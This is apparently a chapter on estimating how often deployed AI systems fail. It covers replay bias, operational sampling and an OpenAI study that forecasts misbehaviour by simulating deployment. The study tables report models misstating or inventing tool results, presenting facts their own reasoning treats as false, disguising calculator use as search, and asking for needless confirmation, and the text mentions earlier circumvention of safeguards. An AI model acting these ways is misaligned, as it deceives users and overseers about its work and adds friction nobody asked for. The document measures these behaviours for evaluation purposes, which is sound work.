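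According to OpenAI, doing better on the incident-derived tests led to safer behaviour in production. It published no test scores or before-and-after rates of unwanted actions to support this. It says only that it had seen no serious circumvention of its safeguards in the several weeks since access resumed. The company changed the training, the monitoring and the users' controls at about the same time, so even a measured drop in incidents would not show how much the tests had contributed.

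### PSA-Eval

*Failure-Centered Runtime Evaluation for Deployed Trilingual Public-Space Agents* (Meng, 2026) proposes PSA-Eval, a routine for handling incidents. The system is a digital receptionist that answers visitors in Mandarin, Cantonese and English in the lobby of an international financial institution. Staff mark a failure, make the smallest repair that might fix it, and rerun the failed question along with related questions on the same type of topic and the same question in the other two languages. They close the case once it has passed in three consecutive batches without causing new failures of the same kind.

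The April 2026 pilot asked the system 27 questions in each language. An automatic grader gave the 81 answers an average of 23.15 points out of 24, but the scores for 14 of the 27 questions differed between languages. The answer to one provocatively worded question got 24 points in English and 15 in Cantonese. The grader rated that Cantonese answer "excellent" for risk. It also gave every answer full marks for consistency between languages, because it received only one answer at a time.

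These results support including the other languages among the neighbours, but they are weak evidence for PSA-Eval as a whole. Meng did not test a repair or measure how often human reviewers agreed with the grader. The pilot covered one system and used one answer per question in each language, so some of the gaps may be random variation.

### Why failures seem to disappear on replay

Engineers often check a repair by replaying the cases that failed. If the model's answers vary between runs, this can make a repair look good even when it does nothing. Suppose 1,000 prompts each have a 10% chance of failing. The team runs each prompt once and saves the roughly 100 that fail as tests. When it replays those tests on the unchanged model, each still has a 10% chance of failing, so about 10 do, an apparent improvement of 90%. But about 90 of the 900 prompts that passed would also fail on a second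 run, so the total would still be about 100.

The size of the effect depends on how failures are spread across prompts. If prompt i fails with probability pᵢ, the share of saved failures that should fail again is

Σpᵢ² / Σpᵢ.

Suppose 40 of the 1,000 prompts always fail, 600 fail 10% of the time and 360 never fail. One run again gives about 100 failures. Replaying those 100 prompts gives about 40 + 6 = 46 failures, a false improvement of 54%. The false improvement disappears only if every prompt that can fail fails every time.

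Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and it is a long-standing problem in medical research. *Considerations for Issues of Regression to the Mean and Contextual Effects* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) explains that people tend to join pain trials when their pain is unusually bad, so many improve without treatment. It recommends measuring pain several times before treatment and including a control group. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* suggests looking at periods when no programme was running. The equivalent for a model is to replay the failures on the unchanged version.

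The team could run each of the 100 saved prompts 20 times on the old version and 20 times on the repaired one. It should exclude the original failing responses from the count, since it chose the prompts because of them. If the old version fails 200 times in 2,000 and the new one 120 times, the repair has cut failures on these prompts by 40%. Running each prompt once on the new version alone would have given about six failures, an apparent improvement of 94% because all 100 prompts originally failed. The old version is the control, so it should run at the same time as the new one, with the same tools and grader, because these may have changed since the incident. The team should also rerun a random sample of prompts that had passed, to see whether the repair has caused failures elsewhere.

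Repeated responses to one prompt are not independent test cases. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) collected eight responses to each of 200 prompts from each of four models, and compared the models prompt by prompt because the same prompts are often hard for different models. Collecting more responses per prompt reduces the randomness within each prompt but not the uncertainty from having only 200 prompts.

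A single run can also mislead a team comparing whole versions. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) reports two apparent gaps between model versions, only one of which held up on retesting. In three runs on the same 30 flawed problems, Claude Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 of them.

Model A gives the same answer each time, but retraining can create a similar false impression of improvement. Suppose a retrained copy also makes 560 errors a week, half of them on images that the old version read correctly. A suite containing only the old version's failures would show 50% fewer errors, even though the weekly total is unchanged. The suite's ordinary cases, if there are enough of them, would reveal the new errors.

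An inconsistent grader has the same effect, even when the answers stay fixed. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts, then repeated the identical comparison. The overall score moved by about one point, but the outcome changed on 21.2% of prompts, most often where the grader had first called a tie. Yorke's grader compared two answers instead of passing or failing one, so the rate may differ for a test suite. Still, a team that saves every answer its grader failed once will save some that the grader would pass if run again. Grading each candidate several times, or having a person confirm it, removes many of these before they enter the suite.

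Choosing the best of several repairs exaggerates the gain as well. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives the expected exaggeration, for candidates compared on a fresh set of cases, as

(1 − h²) × σ × κ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the measured gains, h² is the share of their variance that reflects real differences, and κ grows with the number of candidates. For five candidates, κ is about 1.16. If σ is 3 points and half the variance is noise, the winner's measured gain is about 1.7 points too high on average. The team can get a fair figure by testing the winner again on cases that played no part in the choice.

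Selection may also affect OpenAI's result. To test its new monitor, the company replayed a small set of situations in which the model had previously taken unwanted actions. It reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more of these actions and missed only minor ones. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the model did not necessarily repeat the same actions, because of randomness and imperfect reconstruction of the original conditions. The most serious actions may not have recurred, in which case there were only minor ones to miss. A replay with the old safeguards would have helped settle this, but OpenAI reports none.

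PSA-Eval's rule for closing a case has a related weakness. A prompt that fails 10% of the time has a 73% chance of passing three times in a row, so staff would close most such cases even if the repair had done nothing. Running the prompt many times in each batch would make the rule much stricter with little extra work, since the question, the correct behaviour and the grader are already in place.

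## Estimating how often the model will fail in use

Suppose the hospital's test suite for model A, the invented pneumonia classifier, holds 300 cases and the model fails 120 of them. This 40% failure rate doesn't show how many patients get a wrong reading, because engineers picked most of the cases for being difficult. To estimate the failure rate in use, the team needs cases that represent the images model A receives, or a way to correct for how the test cases differ from those images.

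### Debug testing and operational testing

*Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) distinguishes debug testing from operational testing. In debug testing, testers look for failures in situations that seem likely to go wrong, so that developers can repair the faults. In operational testing, testers draw inputs from the distribution they expect in use and wait for failures to appear. Only operational testing gives a defensible estimate of reliability, the probability that the software does not fail. Incident-derived tests, deliberate edits and automated searches such as SURF are all debug testing.

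Operational testing can improve a system more than debug testing does, even when it finds fewer faults. Frankl and colleagues compared mathematically how reliable a program is after developers have fixed everything that each kind of testing found, and neither kind always produced the more reliable program. Suppose debug testing finds ten faults that each affect one request in a million, while operational testing finds a single fault that affects one in 1,000. Fixing the ten faults lowers the failure rate by 0.001 percentage points, and fixing the single fault lowers it by 0.1 points, a hundred times as much.

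That comparison does not account for harm, as Frankl and colleagues acknowledge. One of the ten rare faults might kill a patient, and operational testing could take millions of requests to find it. In the 1990s some software developers used a method called Cleanroom that mostly skipped debug testing, and the testing expert Boris Beizer objected that the method led to false confidence. A hospital needs both kinds of testing, but it should never report a failure rate from debug tests as the rate in use.

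### The operational profile

Operational testing depends on knowing what the system will receive. *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering* (Musa, 1993) set out a systematic way to describe this with an operational profile, which lists the kinds of input a system receives and the share of each. In *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper*, an article on the StickyMinds website, Musa gives the example of Fone Follower, a call-forwarding service adapted from a real AT&T project. Of the 500 test cases to be divided among its operations, 85 (17%) went to processing fax calls. Musa found that companies usually already had the figures needed for a profile, often in the business department or in records from an earlier release.

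If only the scanner matters, Model A's profile is simply 4% portable scanners and 96% other scanners. A language model's profile is much harder to write. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) notes that it may have to cover combinations of users' purposes, languages, expertise, conversation histories and documents. Logs can help, but important groups of tasks may be rare in them.

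The profile can matter more than the choice of model. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) tested its proposed method on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, which scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test set and 55.2% on another. If 80% of a company's requests resembled the first set and 20% the second, the expected score would be 83.8%. With the shares reversed, it would be 62.3%. The paper's profiles were also illustrative, so its results do not show how reliable the model was for any real group of users.

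A team with a short log should also allow for uncertainty in the shares. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) does this with the imprecise Dirichlet model, which considers a whole range of prior beliefs about usage instead of a single one. In the model's standard form, if m of M logged requests belong to a category, its share lies between

m / (M + s) and (m + s) / (M + s),

where s is the weight given to prior belief. Suppose a shop has logged 48 requests to its new assistant, none about gift cards, and sets s to 2. The share of gift-card requests is then between 0% and 4%. If the assistant fails half of the gift-card tests, these requests add between 0 and 2 percentage points to its overall failure rate. For model A the same calculation puts the portable share between 4.00% and 4.02%, because the hospital has logged 10,000 images.

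### Correcting an uneven sample

Once a team knows the shares, it can audit more cases from a small slice than the slice's traffic would justify and correct for this afterwards. The weighted estimate is

overall error rate = Σ wₖ eₖ,

where wₖ is slice k's share of traffic and eₖ is the error rate observed on a random sample from that slice.

Suppose radiologists audit 500 portable images and 500 others, and find 100 errors among the portable images and 25 among the rest. The raw rate is 125 out of 1,000, or 12.5%. The weighted rate is

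0.04 × 20% + 0.96 × 5% = 5.6%.

The raw figure is more than twice as high because portable images make up half of the audit but only 4% of the traffic.

The alternative is a simple random sample of 1,000 images, which needs no weights. The better choice depends on what the hospital wants to know. Standard error measures how far an estimate typically falls from the true value by the luck of the sample. For a weighted estimate it is

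√ Σ wₖ² eₖ(1 − eₖ) / nₖ,

where nₖ is the number of cases audited in slice k. The table compares three ways to spend 1,000 labels, assuming true error rates of 20% and 5%.

| Portable images audited | Other images audited | Standard error, overall | Standard error, portable |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 40 (simple random sample) | About 960 | 0.73 points | About 6.3 points |
| 500 | 500 | 0.94 points | 1.8 points |
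| 200 | 800 | 0.75 points | 2.8 points |

A range of two standard errors either side of an estimate has roughly 95% confidence. With the simple random sample, the range for the portable error rate would be about 7–33%, which is almost useless for deciding whether those patients are safe. The equal split narrows it to about 16–24% but makes the overall estimate less precise, because only 500 images represent the other 96% of the traffic. Sampling 200 portable images and 800 others is probably the best choice for this hospital, since it loses almost no precision in the overall estimate and more than halves the standard error for portable images.

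When traffic changes, the hospital can update the weights and reuse the slice error rates without new labels. This works only if the mix of images within each slice stays the same. If an outbreak also brought sicker patients, the hospital would need a new audit.

Weighting the slices also doesn't correct for biased sampling within a slice. If the 500 portable images all came from readings that radiologists had corrected, the error rate among them would be close to 100%, and multiplying that rate by 4% would still give a wrong estimate.

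*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) predicts incidents in use without weighting prompts by how common they are in traffic. It averages each model's failure rate equally over 90 prompts, then multiplies by the number of requests. Google's Gemma model failed to refuse in 14.14% of its responses, which would mean 141,400 such incidents in a million requests. But if only one real request in 1,000 resembled the test prompts and the rest never caused this failure, there would be about 141. Collecting 9,000 responses per model does not make the prompts more typical of traffic.

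### Choosing which cases to label

Some labels are much more expensive than others. In *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2019) give the example of a hospital that must perform a biopsy to learn whether a scan shows cancer. They looked for ways to estimate a neural network's accuracy in use from fewer labels.

A team can slice the data by the model's confidence and apply the weighted estimate. If the model is mostly wrong on low-confidence images and mostly right on high-confidence ones, results within each slice are nearly uniform, so the team needs to label only a few images from each. Li and colleagues found that this worked very well when the model suited the data, but much less well when it did not, because its confidence scores were then unreliable. This is a serious drawback because teams usually run such a test when they doubt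 that the model suits their data.

Their alternative uses the last hidden layer, the numbers from which the network computes its answer. The algorithm chooses a small sample of images in which the distribution of these numbers matches that in all the unlabelled data. In experiments with several image models, it needed about half as many labels as simple random sampling for the same precision.

A representative sample of an accurate model's predictions contains few errors, so engineers learn little from it about what to repair. *Operation is the hardest teacher* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2021) presents DeepEST, a method that aims to estimate how often a model fails and to find many failures using the same labels. DeepEST chooses the first case at random. Each later case has an 80% chance of coming from a search that favours likely errors, using low confidence, distance from the training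 data or both. The search also follows links from cases already selected, because errors tend to cluster. The remaining cases are chosen at random, in case the search gets stuck in an area with few errors.

The estimate then corrects for unequal chances of selection. In general, a case ten times as likely to be sampled counts a tenth as much. In tests with four models and three datasets, DeepEST found 5 to 30 times as many errors as existing sampling methods with the same number of labels, and its accuracy estimates were about as precise, often more so.

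Uneven selection can give a poor estimate of the error rate if it takes too few images from a group where the model makes errors. Suppose 90% of images have high confidence, and a team labels 990 low-confidence images and only 10 high-confidence ones. A single error among those 10 adds 9 percentage points to the estimated error rate, and if the team finds none, it may wrongly conclude that confident errors never happen. Model A makes this kind of error when it confidently classifies faint X-rays as healthy, so the hospital should include a reasonable number of randomly chosen high-confidence images in every audit.

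Later research treats this as a general sampling problem. *DeepSample* (2024) defines it for both classifiers and models that predict numbers, for which it uses the average squared error instead of the error rate. It also suggests adding the labelled cases to the training data for the next release, which then needs fresh test cases. *Iterative Assessment and Improvement of DNN Operational Accuracy* (2023) combines sampling with continuous monitoring. An automatic monitor estimates accuracy from the data in use, and people label a new sample only when the monitor indicates a need.

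### Combining human and machine labels

A language model or other program can label thousands of cases cheaply, but it makes mistakes. Prediction-powered inference is a statistical method that uses a small number of human labels to correct a large number of machine labels. For a failure rate, the estimate is

(1/N) Σ f(xᵢ) + (1/n) Σ (yⱼ − f(xⱼ)).

Here f(x) is 1 if the machine marks a case as a failure and 0 otherwise, and y is the human label, coded the same way. The first sum covers N cases that only the machine has labelled. The second covers n randomly chosen cases that both the machine and a human have labelled, and measures the machine's average error.

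Suppose a program reads radiologists' written reports and guesses whether model A was wrong. It marks 740 of 10,000 images as errors, or 7.4%. Radiologists then check 1,000 other images chosen at random from the same weeks. The program marks 70 of these as errors, of which 50 are real and 20 are false alarms, and it misses 6 more. The correction is (6 − 20)/1,000 = −1.4 points, so the estimated error rate is

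7.4% − 1.4% = 6.0%.

The radiologists' labels alone give 56 errors out of 1,000, or 5.6%. The combined estimate is slightly higher because the program marked a smaller share of the images in the radiologists' sample than in the larger set, which suggests that the sample was a little easier than usual. The combined estimate has a standard error of 0.57 percentage points, compared with 0.73 for the radiologists' labels alone. The radiologists would have had to label about 1,600 images to get the same precision without the program.

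The program's mistakes make this estimate less precise but do not bias it, because they are measured on the random sample that people labelled. If the program marked 30% of images at random, the standard error would rise to about 1.7 points, which is higher than if the program were ignored. A refinement of the method multiplies the program's labels by a factor, estimated from the data, that falls towards zero when those labels are useless.

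Teams can easily spoil the correction by having people check only the cases the machine marked. In the example, the radiologists would find the 20 false alarms but not the 6 missed errors, and the estimate would be 5.4% instead of 6.0%. The human labels also have to be right. If radiologists and the program both overlook pneumonia on faint images, the estimated error rate will be precise but wrong.

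### OpenAI's deployment simulation

An audit of production data measures the model already in use, but before a release the team wants to know how often the next version will fail. This is fairly simple to estimate for a classifier, because the hospital can run model B on last month's X-rays and compare its answers with the diagnoses. A conversation is harder to reuse because each user message depends on the model's earlier replies.

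*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, OpenAI, June 2026) describes a five-step method for language models.

1. Choose user messages at random from recent conversations with the deployed model. Keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message, and discard the rest.
2. Have the candidate model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
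4. Add any new kinds to the list of known ones and fix a grading prompt for each. The share of replies that the grader marks is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same graders to real traffic and compare the results with the forecast.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Roughly 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 were with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All four models were "Thinking" versions, which reason before they reply. GPT-5 Thinking graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, covering disallowed content, such as harassment, and deceptive or evasive behaviour, such as inventing a tool's results. Because the conversations are real, the candidate model is less likely to recognise that it is being tested.

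Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two simpler forecasts. One came from OpenAI's existing "Challenging Prompts" tests, which contain production prompts chosen because earlier models had misbehaved on them. These are debug tests in Frankl and colleagues' sense, although they come from real traffic. The other forecast assumed that each kind of misbehaviour would be as common as with the previous model.

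### How accurate the forecasts were

The simulation did best at predicting whether a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common. When the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with 7 of 13 (54%) for Challenging Prompts. These cases pool three model releases and include only disallowed content, because Challenging Prompts do not cover the other categories. Across all 27 cases, including small changes, the simulation got 20 right and Challenging Prompts got 16.

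Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts were on extremism, where no model failed any of the tests, so they could not predict a change. Without those three cases, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 and Challenging Prompts in 7 of 10. Most of the simulation's lead therefore came from extremism. The extremism results do show a weakness of testing with a small set of old failures, because a model can pass all of those tests and still fail in use.

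Forecasting the actual rate was harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error factor of 1.5. If the true rate is 10 in 100,000, a forecast of 15 or 6.7 is off by that factor. Across 60 forecasts for three models, predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. However, forecasts that only separated common kinds of misbehaviour from rare ones would also correlate strongly with the real rates, because some kinds are hundreds of times as common as others.

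For GPT-5.4, the simulation was no better overall than assuming the rates would not change. It was closer in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66, no evidence of an improvement). The table gives some of the rates per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Simulation's forecast | GPT-5.2's real rate | GPT-5.4's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using the browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 1.7 | 11.0 | 35.2 |
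| Presenting facts that its own reasoning treats as untrue | 127.2 | 267.7 | 322.3 |
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 198.2 | 65.0 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 22.6 | 45.0 | 17.6 |
| Harassment | 36.5 | 56.0 | 63.4 |

The simulation correctly predicted a threefold rise in false claims about tools, which a forecast of no change would have missed. But it also predicted that the first behaviour, which OpenAI calls calculator hacking, would become less common. Instead, the rate tripled, reaching 21 times the forecast.

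In eight categories, the simulation's forecast for GPT-5.4 differed from GPT-5.2's real rate by a factor of at least 1.5. The real rate moved in the predicted direction in five of them, which is not enough to rely on without other evidence. Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation was more accurate than assuming the previous rate in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. This comparison is less useful because nobody knows before release which categories will change, and assuming no change is bound to do badly on those that do.

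The direction results were better partly because they compared two simulated rates, one for the old model and one for the new, so any bias that affected both simulations equally cancelled out. For harassment, the simulated rates were 37.6 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4, although GPT-5.2's real rate was 56.0. A team could scale GPT-5.2's real rate by the simulated change. This gives a forecast of 54.4 for GPT-5.4, which is closer to its real rate of 63.4 than the raw forecast of 36.5. The same adjustment makes the forecast for sexual content worse, so it needs testing before anyone adopts it.

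The researchers publicly registered their predictions on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. After the release, they improved the simulation and filed new predictions on 20 April, a day before they first looked at the production results used to check them. The March predictions did not clearly beat a forecast of unchanged rates either (p = 0.64).

The simulation estimated rates better than Challenging Prompts did in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues do not count this as confirmation, because they had corrected an error in the older tests' estimates after seeing the results. To their credit, they reported that correction and another, both of which weakened their case. Still, OpenAI built the method, the models and the graders, and outsiders cannot repeat the study on the company's private data.

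The automated search for new misbehaviour has had even less testing. Researchers ran it on simulated traffic for GPT-5.1 and found that it would have caught calculator hacking before release. They already knew about this behaviour when they ran the search, and it was the only important new misbehaviour that OpenAI knew of in this period. Calculator hacking was also fairly common, so this one success doesn't show how many subtler misbehaviours the search would miss.

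### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the conversations have changed or because the replay does not reproduce the real system. To separate the two causes, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Because the model and conversations matched production, any large gap between the simulated and real rates had to come from the replay environment. They also compared that replay with one in which GPT-5.4 continued GPT-5.2's conversations, which isolated the effect of using older conversations.

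The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main problem was software that generated replies differently from the production system, and they say they have since fixed it. Any team can also check whether its current model behaves the same in replay as it did in use, and this is worth doing before trusting a forecast. If the current model behaves differently in replay, the next model probably will too.

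Using older conversations did less harm to the estimates in this study, but still did some. Rates of misbehaviour often varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next. Williams and colleagues therefore suggest using the most recent traffic. OpenAI also changed its system prompts during these periods, so changes in users' behaviour may not explain all of the variation.

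### Simulated tools for coding agents

Letting an unreleased agent act on live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore used a language model to simulate the tools. When the agent issued a command, this model wrote a result that the real tool might have returned.

They tried this on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff. The simulator had access to the task's original record, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool results and read-only versions of network services. It could also run some commands in the copied code and return the real output. If the new agent repeated a command from the original task, the simulator could return the same result, even if that result was a temporary network fault.

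To judge realism, another model compared a real and a simulated continuation of each task and picked the one it rated as real. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the extra resources and 49.5% of the time with all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

This result is promising, but GPT-5.4 was both the simulator and the judge, and it may not have detected its own habits. A convincing tool result can also be factually wrong in a way that changes what the agent does next. Comparing rates of misbehaviour is a more direct test. OpenAI says the rates for simulated and real GPT-5.4 coding work agreed "just about, within error bars". The study gives forecasts for GPT-5.5 but does not compare them with that model's later behaviour.

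The tasks came only from cases where OpenAI had a complete copy of the code. A company whose agent works with customers' live accounts would find it much harder to reconstruct what those accounts contained at the time.

### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers usually have no production logs, and neither does a company launching its first assistant. Williams and colleagues tested whether WildChat, a public collection of conversations, could substitute for such logs. In 2023 and 2024, WildChat's makers offered people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for permission to publish the conversations.

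Replaying 100,000 WildChat conversations with each of three newer models produced forecasts that were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent OpenAI traffic. The WildChat forecasts also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, which was better than chance but still often wrong.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five models. In 95% of cases, the forecast was within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. That may be accurate enough to tell a failure rate of one reply in 100 from one in 10,000, but not to detect a doubling. The errors were about 37 times as large in six categories related to agents and tools as in the others. This is not surprising, since about two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages and 3% contained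 only a greeting.

Outsiders also cannot normally read a model's private reasoning, which a grader may need to tell a deliberate falsehood from a mistake. For misaligned behaviour, Williams and colleagues found an average error factor of 2.5 when the grader could see the reasoning and 3.1 when it could not, but the difference could be due to chance.

Public data can be used to compare companies that cannot share their logs. Sheahan and Carroll ranked 15 models from four companies using 10,000 WildChat prompts. For the 11 models that also had results from Petri, an Anthropic auditing tool that generates risky scenarios, the two rankings were almost identical. Sheahan and Carroll caution that both methods may mostly measure how good a model is in general. The judge, an OpenAI model, may also have favoured OpenAI's models, and they had no production rates from the other companies to check the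 results against.

A shop launching a chatbot could use public conversations, such as those in WildChat, for a rough first estimate of its failure rate, but should replace them with its own traffic within weeks of launch. WildChat users were trying out a free chatbot, so their questions differ from those of customers tracking a parcel.

### What a single replayed reply leaves out

Deployment simulation replaces only one reply, so it cannot show what the user would have done next. For example, it can show a shop's assistant wrongly promising a refund, but not whether the customer would then send back the goods and ask for the money, or whether an agent with access to payments would pay it.

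The earlier replies in each conversation also come from the old model. If the new model is more likely to misread a customer's first message, a replay that starts at the fifth message would hide this weakness, because the old model has already read the first message correctly. Replays that start at the first message would still reveal it, so a team should report results by the position in the conversation where the replay starts.

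In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns. But the graders marked only the final reply, both in the simulation and in production. A failure that becomes visible only over several replies would be missing from both the forecast and the rate used to check it, so the two could agree and both be too low. Such a test could miss the behaviour of OpenAI's long-running model, whose individual steps looked acceptable but caused problems in sequence. For long-running tasks, the team should replay the whole task in a simulated environment and grade the complete record.

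Rates per reply can also understate how often users encounter a problem. If calculator hacking occurs in 35.2 of every 100,000 replies, and replies are independent, then about 0.35% of ten-reply conversations, or one in 285, will contain it.

### Excluded traffic

OpenAI's forecasts for ChatGPT covered only users who let the company use their data to improve its models. The study also excluded temporary chats, conversations with file attachments, ChatGPT Enterprise customers, OpenAI staff, and traffic from the company's coding product and API. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their rates best represent the traffic they included.

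Leaving out traffic amounts to giving a slice no test cases at all. Suppose 60% of an assistant's conversations are available and 20 in 100,000 replies fail, while the true rate in the other 40% is 80 in 100,000. If both groups have equally long conversations, the overall rate is

0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 80 = 44 in 100,000,

more than twice the estimate. People might choose temporary chats for sensitive subjects, and attachments can cause errors that plain text cannot, so the excluded conversations may well fail at a different rate. Adding more conversations from the available 60% would make the estimate of 20 more precise without bringing it any closer to 44. Checking the forecast after release would not reveal the problem either if the check excluded the same traffic.

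A team can calculate the most that the exclusions could change its estimate of the error rate. If model A's error rate is 5.6% on the images in the log and 2% of all images never reach the log, the true rate is between 5.5% (if the model reads every missing image correctly) and 7.5% (if it reads every one wrongly). If 40% were missing, the range would be 3.4% to 43.4%, and the hospital could learn very little from the estimate about its patients as a whole. The hospital can narrow the range by auditing a small random sample of the missing images by hand. A company whose log excludes private conversations could ask some users for permission to review theirs, although those who agree may differ from those who refuse.

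## Testing conditions the logs do not contain

An audit of last month's images measures how often model A, the invented pneumonia classifier, failed on them. It doesn't show how the model would perform in an epidemic or after a scanner breaks down, because the log contains few such cases or none. Any estimate for those conditions depends on an assumption about how the missing cases relate to the recorded ones. The assumption is fairly weak if the team only changes the mix of recorded cases, and stronger if it simulates new ones or extrapolates a trend.

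### Changing the mix of known slices

If portable scanners produce a share p of the images, model A's error rate is (5 + 15p)%. The error rate reaches the hospital's 8% limit when p is 0.2, five times the present share.

That threshold is uncertain because even an audit of 500 portable images narrows their error rate only to between about 16% and 24%. At a 16% error rate, the model would stay within the limit until portable images made up 27% of the total, but at 24% it would exceed the limit once their share passed 16%. A hospital that expects an outbreak to raise the share to 18% should label more portable images before relying on the model.

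The calculation also assumes that the error rate within each slice stays fixed, which may not hold if an outbreak brings sicker patients. The team can partly check this by comparing each slice's error rate in past weeks with many portable images and in weeks with few. If the portable error rate rose to 26% in the weeks with many, the overall rate at an 18% portable share would be 8.8% instead of 7.7%.

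### The worst subpopulation of a given size

Changing the mix requires a guess about which slice will grow. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) avoids this guess by considering every subpopulation above a chosen size. The user picks a set of recorded attributes Z, such as scanner, age and ward. Let μ(Z) be the model's expected error on inputs with those attributes. The worst subpopulation of size α is the share α of the data with the highest μ(Z), and the result is the average error within it. Investors call the same calculation conditional value-at-risk when they use it to measure the average loss on their worst days.

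If scanner type is the only attribute, the worst tenth of model A's traffic contains all the portable images (4% of the total) and enough others (6%) to fill the tenth:

(0.04 × 20% + 0.06 × 5%) / 0.10 = 11%.

The hospital can also start from its 8% limit and work out the smallest group size at which even the worst group stays within it. For α of at least 4%, the worst group of size α has an error rate of 5% + 0.6%/α, which equals 8% when α is 20%. Any group defined by scanner type that makes up at least 20% of present traffic therefore stays within the limit. Li and colleagues call this size a certificate of robustness. The overall rate also breaks the limit at a 20% portable share, but the match is a coincidence.

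With many attributes, most combinations have too few images to measure μ(Z) directly. Li and colleagues therefore train a second model on part of the labelled data to predict the first model's error from Z. They then average the second model's highest predictions on the rest of the data and correct for its mistakes.

Researchers tested the method on four models that identify land use in satellite images. Using only images taken up to 2013, they calculated each model's average loss, a penalty that is largest for confident wrong answers, and its loss on the subpopulations where it performed worst. They then measured the models' accuracy on images from 2016 to 2018.

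| Model | Average loss, images to 2013 | Accuracy, 2016–2018 | Accuracy in Africa, 2016–2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-based | 2.78 | 56% | 38% |
| DenseNet, ordinary training | 2.78 | 53% | 33% |
| DenseNet, invariant risk minimisation | 2.44 | 51% | 31% |
| DPN-68 | 2.75 | 53% | 31% |

The model with the lowest average loss later had the lowest overall accuracy. The CLIP-based model had the lowest loss on the worst subpopulations and later did best. This is encouraging, but the comparison covers only four models, and the researchers included the CLIP-based one because earlier work had already found it robust.

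In a second test, models predicted doses of the blood thinner warfarin for 4,788 patients. A simple linear model did about as well as more complex ones, even on the worst 5%, but for every model the loss on that 5% was up to six times the average.

The choice of Z largely determines how harsh the test is. If Z included every detail of the image and the correct diagnosis, the worst 5% of model A's traffic would all be errors. The same would be true of any model with an error rate of 5% or more, so the result would not help in choosing between them.

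Performance is also hard to estimate for small groups. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021), a study of patient subpopulations, reports imprecise estimates for some groups because they had few patients and few events. It also notes that the best achievable performance differs between groups, so a low score may reflect a harder task rather than a worse model. *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (2023) proposes adding synthetic test data for small groups, and finds that the worst estimates made this way were closer to the truth than the worst estimates from real test data alone. Neither paper's findings help with a scanner that has never appeared in the log.

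### Named and bounded shifts

The worst subpopulation may also be one that could never occur. Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022), in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, give the example of a model that predicts a disease partly from whether a doctor ordered a laboratory test. Doctors test sick patients more often, but a new testing policy could weaken that link. In a simple simulation, a search for the worst 20% within groups of patients results in a policy of testing every healthy patient and no sick ones.

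They instead name the relation that may change and limit how much it can change. The user adds an amount δ to the log-odds of an event, such as ordering a test, and the method searches for the most harmful δ within the limit. Everything else stays fixed, including the distribution of test results in sick and healthy patients.

For model A, the event could be the use of a portable scanner. Its present share is 4%, or odds of 1 to 24, and a 20% share means odds of 1 to 4. The model therefore breaks its limit if the odds rise more than sixfold, which corresponds to δ = ln 6 ≈ 1.8. The hospital can discuss whether a sixfold rise is realistic more easily than an abstract "worst tenth".

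The search gets harder with dozens of attributes. One approach is to reweight the recorded cases to match each possible shift, but large shifts give a few cases enormous weights. If half of all images became portable, each recorded portable image would count 12.5 times, and a random sample of 1,000 images would be worth only about 150. Thams and colleagues instead approximate the loss with a quadratic curve:

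L(δ) ≈ L(0) + gᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ,

where g and H describe how the loss varies with the shifting attributes in the existing data. This is quick to optimise and accurate for small shifts. For large ones it can mislead. At the sixfold rise in odds, it would put model A's error rate at 7.5%, when the true figure is 8%.

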